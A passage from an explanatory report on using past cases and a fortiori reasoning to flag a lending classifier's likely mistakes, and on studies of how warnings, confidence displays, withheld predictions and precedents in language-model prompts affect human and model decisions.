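One such past case is enough, and the rule doesn't use a distance measure. An applicant who earns 5,000 and owes 90,000 differs greatly from the borrower who earned 30,000, but that borrower's default still applies. A defaulter who earned 24,900 and owed 12,000 is almost identical to the applicant who earns 25,000, but strictly speaking that default doesn't force the same outcome for the applicant, who earns 100 more.

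The rule can help with rare exceptions, such as the identity theft victim whom the classifier wrongly refuses. Suppose the application form records that a thief caused the old default, and the lender treats this as favouring repayment. Thousands of past borrowers with an old default defaulted again, but the lender can distinguish them all because none was a victim of identity theft. If an earlier victim repaid despite having a lower income and higher debts than the applicant, the lender can't distinguish that case, so it alone counts against the refusal. The rule can't help if the form doesn't record identity theft.

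### Arguing over a difference

The best available past case is often better than the new one in some ways and worse in others. In *A Top-Level Model of Case-Based Argumentation for Explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) handle this with a game between a proponent, who defends the black box's prediction, and an opponent, who attacks it. A program plays both sides, using the training data and the black box's outputs.

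Suppose the classifier predicts repayment for an applicant with an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and six years in the same job. The game could go like this:

1. Cite a case. The proponent cites a borrower who repaid with an income of 40,000, debts of 10,000 and two years in the job.
2. Distinguish it. The opponent replies that the new applicant has higher debts.
3. Play down the difference. The proponent answers that the higher income and the longer time in the job make up for the extra debt.
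4. Cite a counterexample. The opponent cites the borrower with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000 who defaulted.
5. Answer the counterexample. The proponent replies that if the extra debt doesn't matter, the case from step 1 fits the new applicant with no relevant difference left, so the prediction stands.

When features are either present or absent, the proponent can also argue that one feature substitutes for another. In Prakken and Ratsma's running example, a plaintiff won a trade-secrets case in which the defendant had obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff. In a new case, the defendant bribed an employee. The proponent can argue that bribery substitutes for deception, because both are questionable ways to get a secret. Someone who knows the subject has to tell the program which substitutions are reasonable.

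The proponent can always win, as long as some past case with the predicted outcome is available to cite, because the rules allow it to claim that a difference doesn't matter without giving a reason. Winning is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right. What helps the lender is seeing what the proponent had to assume:

- If a past case forces the predicted outcome and none forces the opposite, the proponent needs no assumptions.
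- If no past case forces either outcome, the proponent has to assume that some features make up for others. A loan officer can judge whether an extra 5,000 of income and four more years in a job really make up for 2,000 of debt.
- If a past case forces the opposite outcome, accepting the prediction means contradicting that case. This is the strongest objection, and the lender should look for an error in the prediction or in the old record.

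### How well the test finds mistakes

Prakken and Ratsma checked how often a past case forced the outcome that a classifier had predicted. They used records of university admissions and of phone customers who stayed or left. The last column below gives the AUROC that follows from their percentages if every prediction without such support counts as flagged.

| Data | Correct predictions with support | Wrong predictions with support | AUROC of the flag |
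| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions, 500 cases | 95.1% | 68.8% | 0.63 |
| Phone customers, 500 cases | 75.6% | 59.3% | 0.58 |
| Phone customers, 7,032 cases | 96.9% | 93.5% | 0.52 |

At the flagging rates from the admissions data, a lender whose classifier makes 400 mistakes in 10,000 predictions would flag 125 of those mistakes and about 470 correct predictions. About 21% of the flagged predictions would be mistakes, compared with 4% of predictions chosen at random. This estimate is rough because the admissions classifier made few mistakes.

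On the full set of phone customers, the flag is almost useless, because a bigger case base is more likely to contain a past case that supports a prediction, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Nearest neighbours, by contrast, usually become more informative as the case base grows.

Prakken and Ratsma also found that the best classifier did better on customers whose outcome no other record contradicted (an F1 score of 0.891) than on the rest (0.722). They suggest telling users when a case belongs to the second group. However, the comparison used each customer's true outcome, which a lender doesn't have when it makes a prediction. As the closest substitute, the lender can check whether its past cases force both outcomes for the same customer.

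### Why past cases contradict each other

Two past cases contradict each other if one had a certain outcome and the other, though at least as strong for that outcome, had the opposite one. A case base with no such pairs is consistent. Among the 7,032 phone customers, 48.4% were free of contradictions, although deleting 11.4% of the records would have removed every contradiction. In the sample of 500, 84.2% were free of contradictions. Contradictions have several possible causes, and the lender should respond to each differently.

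One cause of conflict between cases is a feature that doesn't always favour the same outcome. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) gives the example of blood pressure, which can point to illness when it is very high or very low. Van Woerkom and colleagues examined an artificial dataset about a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. Spouses of in-patients qualified if they lived near the hospital, and spouses of out-patients qualified if they lived far away, so a greater distance could count for or against eligibility. When they removed such features and adjusted the labels to match, consistency rose from 48.5% to 100%.

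The earlier lending example has the same problem, since earning dollars helps with a dollar loan but hurts with a local-currency one. The lender could replace the two currency features with one that records whether the currencies match.

A program can get a feature's direction wrong even when the feature has one. Prakken and Ratsma inferred each direction from the feature's correlation with the outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all features together. In the phone-customer data, with duplicates removed, switching to logistic regression raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6% without changing the records. A lender should therefore have someone check the directions before it takes a contradiction seriously.

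Chance is harder to deal with. Van Woerkom and colleagues applied the rule to 5,873 people arrested in Florida, where the outcome was whether each person reoffended within two years. Only 8.1% of the cases were free of contradictions. Two unusual people caused much of the conflict. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences reoffended, which forces a prediction of "will reoffend" for about 5,000 others. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences didn't reoffend, which forces a prediction of "won't reoffend" for about 4,000.

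The researchers then kept only age and earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the outputs of a simple risk rule. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%. They point out that one person's reoffending sets no precedent for how others will behave, but a judgement about one person's risk should bind later judgements.

Repayment is like reoffending in this respect. If a loan officer refused someone with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000, fairness requires a reason for approving someone who earns less and owes more. But if a borrower with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000 defaulted, that may just have been bad luck. The lender can still reason a fortiori from default rates. Suppose 120 of 200 borrowers with roughly that income and debt defaulted. Other things being equal, people who earn less and owe more should default at least 60% of the time, so a prediction that one of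 them will repay looks doubtful. If only ten of the 200 had defaulted, predicting repayment would be reasonable, but under the formal rule any one of those ten defaults would still require a prediction of "will default".

Missing features can also make sound decisions look contradictory. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts reoffending, and the news outlet ProPublica published a widely used dataset of its scores. In *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) found that the program's main risk scores were 0% to 14% consistent, depending on the score and the method. They think this is probably because COMPAS also uses facts missing from the dataset, such as drug problems. If the loan officer who refused the borrower with an income of 30,000 knew about a pending lawsuit, the refusal is weak evidence about an applicant without one.

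The earlier case's record may be wrong. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that the program's recommended levels of supervision agreed perfectly with its risk scores on a scale of 1 to 10, but not with the raw scores behind them. This led them to find errors in the dataset's conversion of raw scores to the 1-to-10 scale, which earlier researchers seem to have missed. A lender could look for faulty records in the same way, by first checking the past cases that contradict the most others.

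Finally, the policy may have changed. If the lender used to refuse anyone with debts above 10,000 and has since raised the limit to 15,000, an old refusal at 12,000 no longer counts against an approval. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two court decisions force opposite outcomes for a third case, and concludes that the facts alone leave its outcome uncertain. To resolve such a conflict, the lender would need to know which decision is more recent and which policy applied, so it should store the date and the policy with every decision.

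### Choosing between conflicting precedents

Deleting contradictory cases makes a case base consistent but throws away evidence. Peters and colleagues keep the cases and measure how much support each one has, which they call its authoritativeness. For a past case *c*, let *n*<sub>a</sub> be the number of cases that are at least as strong for its outcome and ended the same way, including *c* itself. Let *n*<sub>d</sub> be the number that are at least as strong but ended the other way. The relative version is

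α(*c*) = *n*<sub>a</sub> / (*n*<sub>a</sub> + *n*<sub>d</sub>).

Suppose the lender has 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 defaulted. Sixty of the 1,000 earned no more than 30,000 and owed at least 10,000, and 45 of those 60 defaulted. The case of a borrower who earned 30,000, owed 10,000 and defaulted then has a relative authoritativeness of 45/60 = 0.75. Suppose another borrower earned 200,000, more than anyone else, and defaulted despite owing nothing. All 1,000 borrowers have incomes and debts that favor default at least as strongly as this borrower's, but only 100 defaulted, so this case has a relative authoritativeness of 100/1,000 = 0.10.

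The relative version does not account for the number of cases used to calculate the ratio. An absolute version divides *n*<sub>a</sub> by the size of the case base. Peters and colleagues also tried combining the two versions, either by multiplying them or by taking their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number. They preferred the harmonic mean. Using it to choose which cases to cite reduced the number of times a cited case forced the wrong outcome from 19,484 to 4 on the phone customers, and from 62,600 to 16 on US Supreme Court decisions.

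These results show that the cited cases conflict less, but not that they are better at revealing a classifier's mistakes. In the lending example, the harmonic mean ranks the freak case, the rich defaulter, above the ordinary default. The ordinary default has an absolute score of 45/1,000 = 0.045, which gives a harmonic mean of about 0.085. The rich defaulter scores 0.10 on both measures, so its mean is also 0.10. The relative version ranks the two cases sensibly, but on the Supreme Court data it raised the average number of equally good precedents from 29 to 345, compared with 44 for the harmonic mean. This makes the choice of any one precedent more arbitrary. For finding mistakes, a lender could use the relative version and ignore cases that too few others support.

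Peters and colleagues also suggest building the case base from the black box's own earlier predictions when the training data isn't available. On the phone customers, this produced fewer contradictions than using the true labels, probably because the classifier gave exceptional customers the usual label. They see an advantage in staying close to what the model has learned, but this is a serious disadvantage for a lender looking for mistakes. The classifier would have labelled the earlier identity theft victim a defaulter, so the one past case that could have exposed the new mistake would instead support it.

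### Cases that no precedent decides

A fortiori reasoning often gives no answer. If income and debts are the only features, the lender could always meet an applicant who earns more than every past defaulter and owes more than every past borrower who repaid. Past defaults can't decide this case because the applicant's income is higher, and past repayments can't because the debts are higher. Van Woerkom and colleagues similarly prove that no finite set of past cases can decide every new one when the features are age and earlier offences.

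A past case is less likely to apply when there are more features. If a new case were equally likely to be stronger or weaker than a past one on each feature, a given past case would apply a quarter of the time with two features and about once in a million with 20. Past cases apply more often in real data, because many features are yes-or-no answers on which two cases are often equal. The phone data had 21 features, yet at least one past case supported the true outcome for 91.5% of customers.

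The lender can use a distance measure for the undecided cases. A Utrecht master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, develops an approach of this kind.

*Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni) avoids the problem by starting with a default answer and letting more specific past cases overrule more general ones. In its example, Bob wants to know whether a spare room will rent for £800 to £900 a month, and the default answer is yes. Small rooms have rented for less, which overrules the default. But a small room with its own bathroom rented within the range, which overrules the case of small rooms. Bob's room is small and has its own bathroom, so the answer is yes.

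This method always gives an answer, and it doesn't need to know which outcome each feature favours. It also handles exceptions well. "Old default caused by identity theft" is more specific than "old default", so the earlier identity-theft victim's repayment would overrule the other borrowers' defaults. However, the method ignores any past case with a feature that the new one lacks. Prakken and Ratsma object that this can discard the best evidence. If a past borrower repaid despite also having lost a job, that is a strong reason to expect repayment from a similar applicant who is still employed, but the method would ignore that case.

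### Past decisions in a language model's prompt

A lender might also ask a language model to use a written policy to decide requests, such as late-fee waivers, and show it similar past cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues tested how such cases affect the model's answer by changing the cases' recorded decisions and facts separately.

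They paraphrased nine public policies, including those for Steam game refunds and Southwest flight refunds, and selected 65 requests that were close calls. On each of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, approved between a quarter and three-quarters of four attempts without past cases. For each request, one of the researchers wrote six near-copies with one to five details changed. Under the policy, three of them deserved approval and three deserved denial. The model then saw the policy, the request and one of these sets of three, marked "approve", marked "deny" or with no decision. It was told to decide by the written criteria. The table shows how often it approved the request:

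| Decision recorded on the past cases | Facts that deserve approval | Facts that deserve denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When shown no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the time. Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after ones that deserved denial. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 32.7 points for the decisions and 21.0 for the facts. On a second set of policies, written for the study, changing the recorded decisions shifted the approval rate by 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku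 5.5.

A fortiori reasoning would recommend part of this pattern. In one example, a customer wants a refund for a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours, after an update removed an advertised feature. One past case is the same except that the customer bought the game 200 days ago and played it for 120 hours. If the company refunded that customer, it has even more reason to refund this one. If it refused, the refusal is easy to distinguish because that customer had owned and played the game for much longer. Consistent with this, the highest approval rate in the table comes from weak requests marked "approve", and the lowest from strong requests marked "deny".

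But a fortiori reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the facts had their effect even when the model saw no past decisions. The request may look worse beside stronger ones. Yao and colleagues also had three people judge 40 of the requests. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests these people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny, so the effect wasn't just a correction towards the right answer.

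The recorded decisions had a much larger effect when the past cases were closer to the request. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the decisions' effect was 42.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, and 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points. A search that finds closer matches therefore gives old decisions more influence on new ones, whether or not the old decisions were right.

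It's less clear how much past decisions matter when a request isn't a close call. Past decisions on near-copies of other requests moved DeepSeek by only 4.0 points on cases outside the selected group. But Luna gave the same answer every time to 45 of the 65 requests when it saw no past cases, and near-copies of those 45 still moved it by 27.2 points.

### When the recorded decision is wrong

Yao and colleagues then tested what happens when some stored decisions are wrong. They built a store of 468 past cases under the invented policies and reversed up to half of the decisions, choosing cases at random in one version and the cases that the search ranked highest in another. For each of 34 close-call requests, they gave DeepSeek the three best matches.

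They compared several remedies, including having a model decide each past case again from its facts and showing that decision instead of the stored one. The table gives the results when a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed. Each number is the net shift in the model's answers toward the wrong decisions, in percentage points, compared with its answers when every stored decision was right.

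| What the model saw | Reversed at random | Reversed in the top-ranked cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored decisions | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored decisions, with an instruction to work out each one again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Facts only | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| Decisions rechecked by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 |
| Decisions rechecked by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| No past cases | 7.8 | 18.6 |

Wrong decisions can't influence a model that sees no past cases, but its row isn't zero because it also loses the help of the correct ones. Small differences in the table therefore mean little. The large differences suggest that rechecking removes most of the harm, and that telling the model to be careful does almost nothing when the errors are in the cases it sees most often. Asking the model four times and taking the majority answer didn't help either (17.6 and 43.1 points).

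Rechecking introduces new mistakes. On the planned measure, which also counted the checkers' errors, it reduced the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of the 70% target. Even when every stored decision was right, rechecking changed 21.6% to 30.4% of the answers, compared with 14.7% when the researchers simply asked again.

The lender could recheck old fee waivers by asking a model what the right decision was, because the policy and the facts largely determine it. To recheck a recorded default, the lender has to go back to the payment records rather than ask a model whether the borrower should have defaulted.

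## What should the user be told, and does a warning help?

Suppose the lender's second system flags a loan application because the classifier predicts repayment but seven of the ten most similar past borrowers defaulted. The loan officer still has to decide. The system could show the officer the flag alone, a number, a sentence about the past borrowers, or their records, or it could hide the classifier's prediction.

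The form of a warning affects how people respond, but often not in the way its designers wanted. Some warnings make people doubt right and wrong predictions alike. Showing people past cases from several likely outcomes helped them reject wrong predictions, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Clinicians who knew a system was withholding some of its predictions missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. People using a model with warnings have rarely done better than both people working alone and the model alone, and many studies don't measure all three.

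### Five ways to warn about one application

*U-Lens* (2026) sorts the ways of showing uncertainty into numbers, graphics and words. For the flagged application, the officer's screen could show any of these:

| Form | What the loan officer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Bare flag | "Will repay. Please check." |
| Number | "Will repay. Support from similar past cases: −0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1." |
| Sentence | "Will repay. Of the ten most similar past borrowers, three repaid and seven defaulted." |
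| Cases on both sides | "Will repay. This applicant: income 32,000, debts 11,000. Most similar borrower who repaid: income 36,000, debts 9,000. Most similar borrower who defaulted: income 31,000, debts 12,000." |
| Withheld prediction | "No prediction for this application. Please decide yourself." |

The number is the ICM value for three supporting cases and seven contrary ones. The sentence follows a template by van der Waa and colleagues, which gives the confidence value, the number of similar cases, and how many support or contradict the advice.

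A bare flag is quick to read but easy to misunderstand. With the flag from the first section, 77.4% of the flagged predictions are right, so an officer who takes "please check" to mean "wrong" will reverse many good predictions. The lender could prevent this by adding that about 23 in 100 flagged predictions are wrong. A sentence explaining the flag gives the officer a reason for the doubt, and a display of the past borrowers lets the officer judge whether they resemble the applicant. Withholding the prediction prevents the officer from copying a mistake, but also from using a prediction that may be right.

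### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Trust is how people feel about a system, reliance is whether they follow it, and accuracy is whether their final decisions are right. A warning can change one of these without improving the others. For example, a loan officer might say they trust the system more now that it flags its likely mistakes, but still approve the same loans.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. One measure of it, used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), is how often people end up with the right answer after first disagreeing with the AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had first chosen a wrong answer kept it about half the time when the AI suggested the right one. When the AI was wrong, they followed it about a third of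 the time.

Even a person who catches many mistakes can do worse than the model alone. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong predictions that the officer rejects, and *r* the share of right predictions that the officer rejects. With two possible outcomes, the officer beats the classifier only if

*p* × *w* > (1 − *p*) × *r*.

If 4% of all predictions are wrong and the officer rejects half of those, the officer can reject at most 2.1% of the correct ones before doing worse than the classifier. Among flagged predictions, of which 22.6% are wrong, the limit rises to 14.6%. A flag can therefore help even an officer with middling judgement, as long as the officer accepts the unflagged predictions.

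Many experiments compare assisted people only with unassisted people, which is an easier test than comparing them with the AI alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, they got 48.8% right, although their confidence had risen. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but not the AI alone.

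### Is it bad if a warning lowers confidence?

In *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*, Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) tested a case-based system that explained its predictions in generated text and estimated its confidence in them. The system gave notes of caution when it was uncertain. From a preliminary user evaluation, they concluded that these notes appear to damage users' confidence.

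A drop in confidence after a warning is a problem only if it is too large or affects the wrong predictions. An officer who is 95% sure of a flagged prediction should become less sure, since fewer than four in five flagged predictions are right. The warning does harm if the officer's confidence in that prediction drops to 40%, or if the officer also starts to doubt the unflagged predictions.

Some warnings seem to make users doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an earlier study in which hedged wording made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate. Other warnings have little effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI was less certain. In the group that also saw an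 explanation of the AI's uncertainty, for example, average confidence was 5.68 out of 7 when certainty was low and 5.87 when it was high. But the explanation changed neither confidence nor how much people said they relied on the AI. Confidence in that group was almost the same whether the AI's advice was right (5.80) or wrong (5.76).

People can also become less confident and more accurate at the same time. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether an image classifier would label each photograph as being about baseball. After each prediction, they saw the classifier's answer. In the last two of three rounds, one group also saw the four photographs most similar to the one being judged, as measured by the classifier's own features. In the final round, this group predicted 14.3 of 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the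 other group. Its average confidence over the last two rounds was slightly lower, at 4.75 out of 7 against 4.89.

The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so always predicting success would have scored 14. Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at labelling the photographs themselves, a task at which they were much better than the classifier. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% to about 93%, while the control group's stayed at about 98%. A row of similar borrowers who defaulted could likewise mislead a loan officer who knows something reassuring about an applicant.

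### Can people learn to use a confidence number?

People can learn what a confidence number means with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer about which colour had more, and the AI's confidence. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence number was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 trials whether they had judged it correctly.

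| Confidence shown | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people who saw the AI's confidence did much better than the 50% that either they or the AI could have achieved alone. They also learned to correct for an overconfident AI. But 44% of those who saw reversed confidence failed to learn the pattern, so a lender shouldn't mix scores where high means safe with scores where high means doubtful.

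The lender can't easily reproduce this training, because outcomes arrive slowly and, at a 4% error rate, 50 applications would contain only about two mistakes. It could instead train officers on old applications with known outcomes, including many that the classifier got wrong.

Cau and Spano (2025) tested a situation closer to the lender's in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They had 288 people each decide on eight loan requests, with different kinds of help from an AI. People relied on the AI more, and found the task less demanding, when its confidence was high. Relying more on a confident AI is useful only if the confidence is justified, and the classifier's 0.99 for the postcode with the closed factory isn't justified. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would reverse the prediction, raised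 accuracy. However, these explanations increased reliance mainly when the AI was right, so the gain may not have come from catching mistakes.

The effect of confidence also depends on the task. When people answered questions with AI help in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence didn't strongly predict whether they switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

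With language models, designers must also choose how much of the answer each warning covers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions each, with answers written in advance by an OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on the uncertain words.

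None of these displays improved accuracy. People got 65.7% of questions right without any uncertainty information, 61.7% with a single score, 64.6% with a score for each step and 64.8% with shaded words, and these differences could be due to chance. All four groups beat the model's 50%, but they could also search the web. No group worked without the model, so the study doesn't show whether people do better with it than alone.

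The warnings did change people's behaviour. People agreed with the model more often when it shaded uncertain words (73.0% of the time, against 67.4% without any warning), perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those without scores, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. People may therefore rely on a detailed warning instead of checking, when it should encourage them to check.

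The warning's wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

### What people make of past cases

Van der Waa and colleagues described three confidence measures to ship operators: ICM, the neural network's own score and a rescaled version of that score. The operators could explain ICM most accurately in their own words, but they preferred the network's own score. They considered confidence hard to judge in their work, so they expected a good measure to be complicated. However, when they saw the measures applied to realistic situations, they preferred ICM's explanations on average, because these referred to past cases.

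In a separate survey, 40 people ranked five ways a self-driving car could support its advice to turn on automatic driving. They preferred a general summary of the car's past experience to one that also described an occasion when the advice had been wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. The example may also have added little because the summary already counted the failures. Neither study measured decisions, so neither can show which display would help a loan officer catch mistakes.

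Gates, Leake and Wilkerson also found in *Cases are King* that people dislike contrary cases. They analysed the ratings of 89 people who saw predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with the most similar past case, and sometimes also the most similar case on the other side of the limit. Adding the contrary case lowered ratings by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale, both for how convincing the explanation was and for how far people would trust the system in future.

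About half of the predictions in this study were wrong, though, and the participants didn't know which. A good display should make wrong predictions less convincing, so to judge the contrary case fairly, we would need to know whether it lowered the ratings of wrong predictions more than those of right ones. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson also describe an earlier experiment in which contrary cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was incorrect, which is when they matter to the lender.

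The user study of PCNN, the method that re-ranks a classifier's top answers using past cases, did measure decisions. Nguyen and colleagues showed 60 people without special training photographs of birds with the system's predicted species, and asked them to accept or reject each prediction. Each person judged 30 photographs from a set in which half the predictions were wrong. Of the 60, 33 also saw five training images of the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one image from each of the five most likely species.

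| | Predicted species only | Five likely species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |

People who see only the predicted species have little reason to reject it, because a wrongly predicted species usually looks much like the correct one. When they see several species, they can tell that another one fits better.

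The result depends heavily on the share of wrong predictions. In ordinary use the system is right on 88.59% of photographs. If people accepted and rejected predictions at the same rates, those who saw only the predicted species would be right about 83% of the time and those who saw five species about 76%, so both groups would do better by accepting every prediction. By the inequality above, people who see five species are more accurate than the system alone only when more than about 29% of the predictions are wrong. The lender should therefore use such a display only for flagged predictions, and its flag would need a precision above 22.6%.

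In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), users who saw examples from the predicted class accepted 66.8% of wrong bird predictions, compared with 58.8% for users who saw no examples. The two groups judged different classifiers, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. The PCNN paper mistakenly gives the first figure as 81.5%, which is the share of all predictions, right or wrong, that users accepted.

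Marking the matching parts of the photographs seemed to help. When users saw which patches of the bird one of the systems had matched to each example, they accepted only 46.6% of wrong predictions, and their overall accuracy was 69.72%, compared with 65.50% for users without examples. But with photographs of everyday things, users without examples did best, perhaps because people gain little from seeing five examples of something they already recognize, such as a toaster.

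Reasons against a prediction don't have to come from past cases. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which evidence for other answers reduced over-reliance more than explanations that supported the prediction. It proposes showing users evidence for other answers when their trust is high.

### When the system hides its prediction

Designers of systems that withhold doubtful predictions usually assume that people will then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute breathing failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment.

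Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a hidden prediction didn't mean the patient lacked the condition. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide the prediction:

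| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments probably isn't. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or focused more on the conditions whose predictions they could see. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had.

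Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right, so the clinicians easily beat the model on these decisions, but they did no better than clinicians working alone. The experiment gave withholding an unusually good chance to help, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A lender that withheld every flagged prediction would mostly hide correct ones. The study didn't test leaving a prediction visible with a flag, so it doesn't establish whether the yellow flag that Sargeant and colleagues prefer leads to better decisions than withholding.

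Withholding some predictions can also change how people respond to the ones they do see. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. With the selective AI, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they got, while other people tended to accept less. The AI withheld advice at random, so better advice can't explain the difference. Wolczynski and colleagues think self-described experts find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement, while other people miss the help.

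All of the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it was good, and nobody could have outperformed the AI by rejecting its advice. If an officer accepts more of a classifier's predictions because some are withheld, the officer will also accept more of the wrong predictions that are still shown.

### False alarms and tired users

In the same experiment, self-described experts accepted less advice over time, although the advice was always good and nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using an AI's input because weighing it took too much effort. Other research they cite found that frequent alerts in clinical systems led doctors to accept fewer of them. If people tire even of good advice, they will probably tire faster of warnings that are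 mostly false.

Few controlled experiments seem to have varied the false-alarm rate of flags on a model's predictions. The best-known evidence on false alarms comes from other kinds of alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security, attributes much of the problem to how rare real attacks are. It measures fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates and by how much an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift. A lender could track both for its loan officers.

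A low false-alarm rate can still mean a lot of alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that detects hidden road hazards by sound and sets its threshold according to how many false alarms a driver can tolerate. Allowing false alarms in 1% of the short time windows without a hazard led to 58 false alarms an hour, and allowing 5% led to 262. Few drivers would put up with an alarm every minute, though these are rough figures from about six minutes of hazard-free sound.

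The lender's flag marks 12.4% of predictions, so an officer who handles 50 applications a day would see about six flags, about five of them false. If the officers grew tired and checked only 60% of the flags, chosen roughly at random, they would look at about 168 of the 280 mistakes that the flag marks. A stricter flag that marks half of the wrong predictions and 2% of the right ones would produce only 392 flags, 200 of them on real mistakes. If the officers checked all of those, they would catch more mistakes with less than a third as many warnings. The lender could therefore set the threshold according to how many flags officers will reliably check in a day.

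The lender could also let the classifier decide the clear cases and send officers only the doubtful ones. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tried this with images. They automatically accepted the most confident predictions and asked people to accept or reject the rest. Averaged over four classifiers, this raised accuracy on everyday photographs from 85.83% for the classifiers alone to 87.94%. On birds, which most participants couldn't identify, the gain was only 0.02 percentage points.

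## When is the explanation given with a warning or correction false?

A loan officer who sees a flag will want a reason for it, and the reason can be false even when the flag is right. Suppose the classifier refuses a victim of identity theft, the second system flags the refusal, and the lender overrides it and grants the loan. By now the lender has records of 40 earlier victims, of whom 38 repaid. Someone who reads the file later could ask three questions:

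| Question | A true answer | What the answer depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the classifier refuse? | The old default raised its estimate of the risk more than anything else did. | How the classifier processed the application |
| Why did the second system flag the refusal? | Most of the ten most similar past borrowers repaid. | The second system's own calculation |
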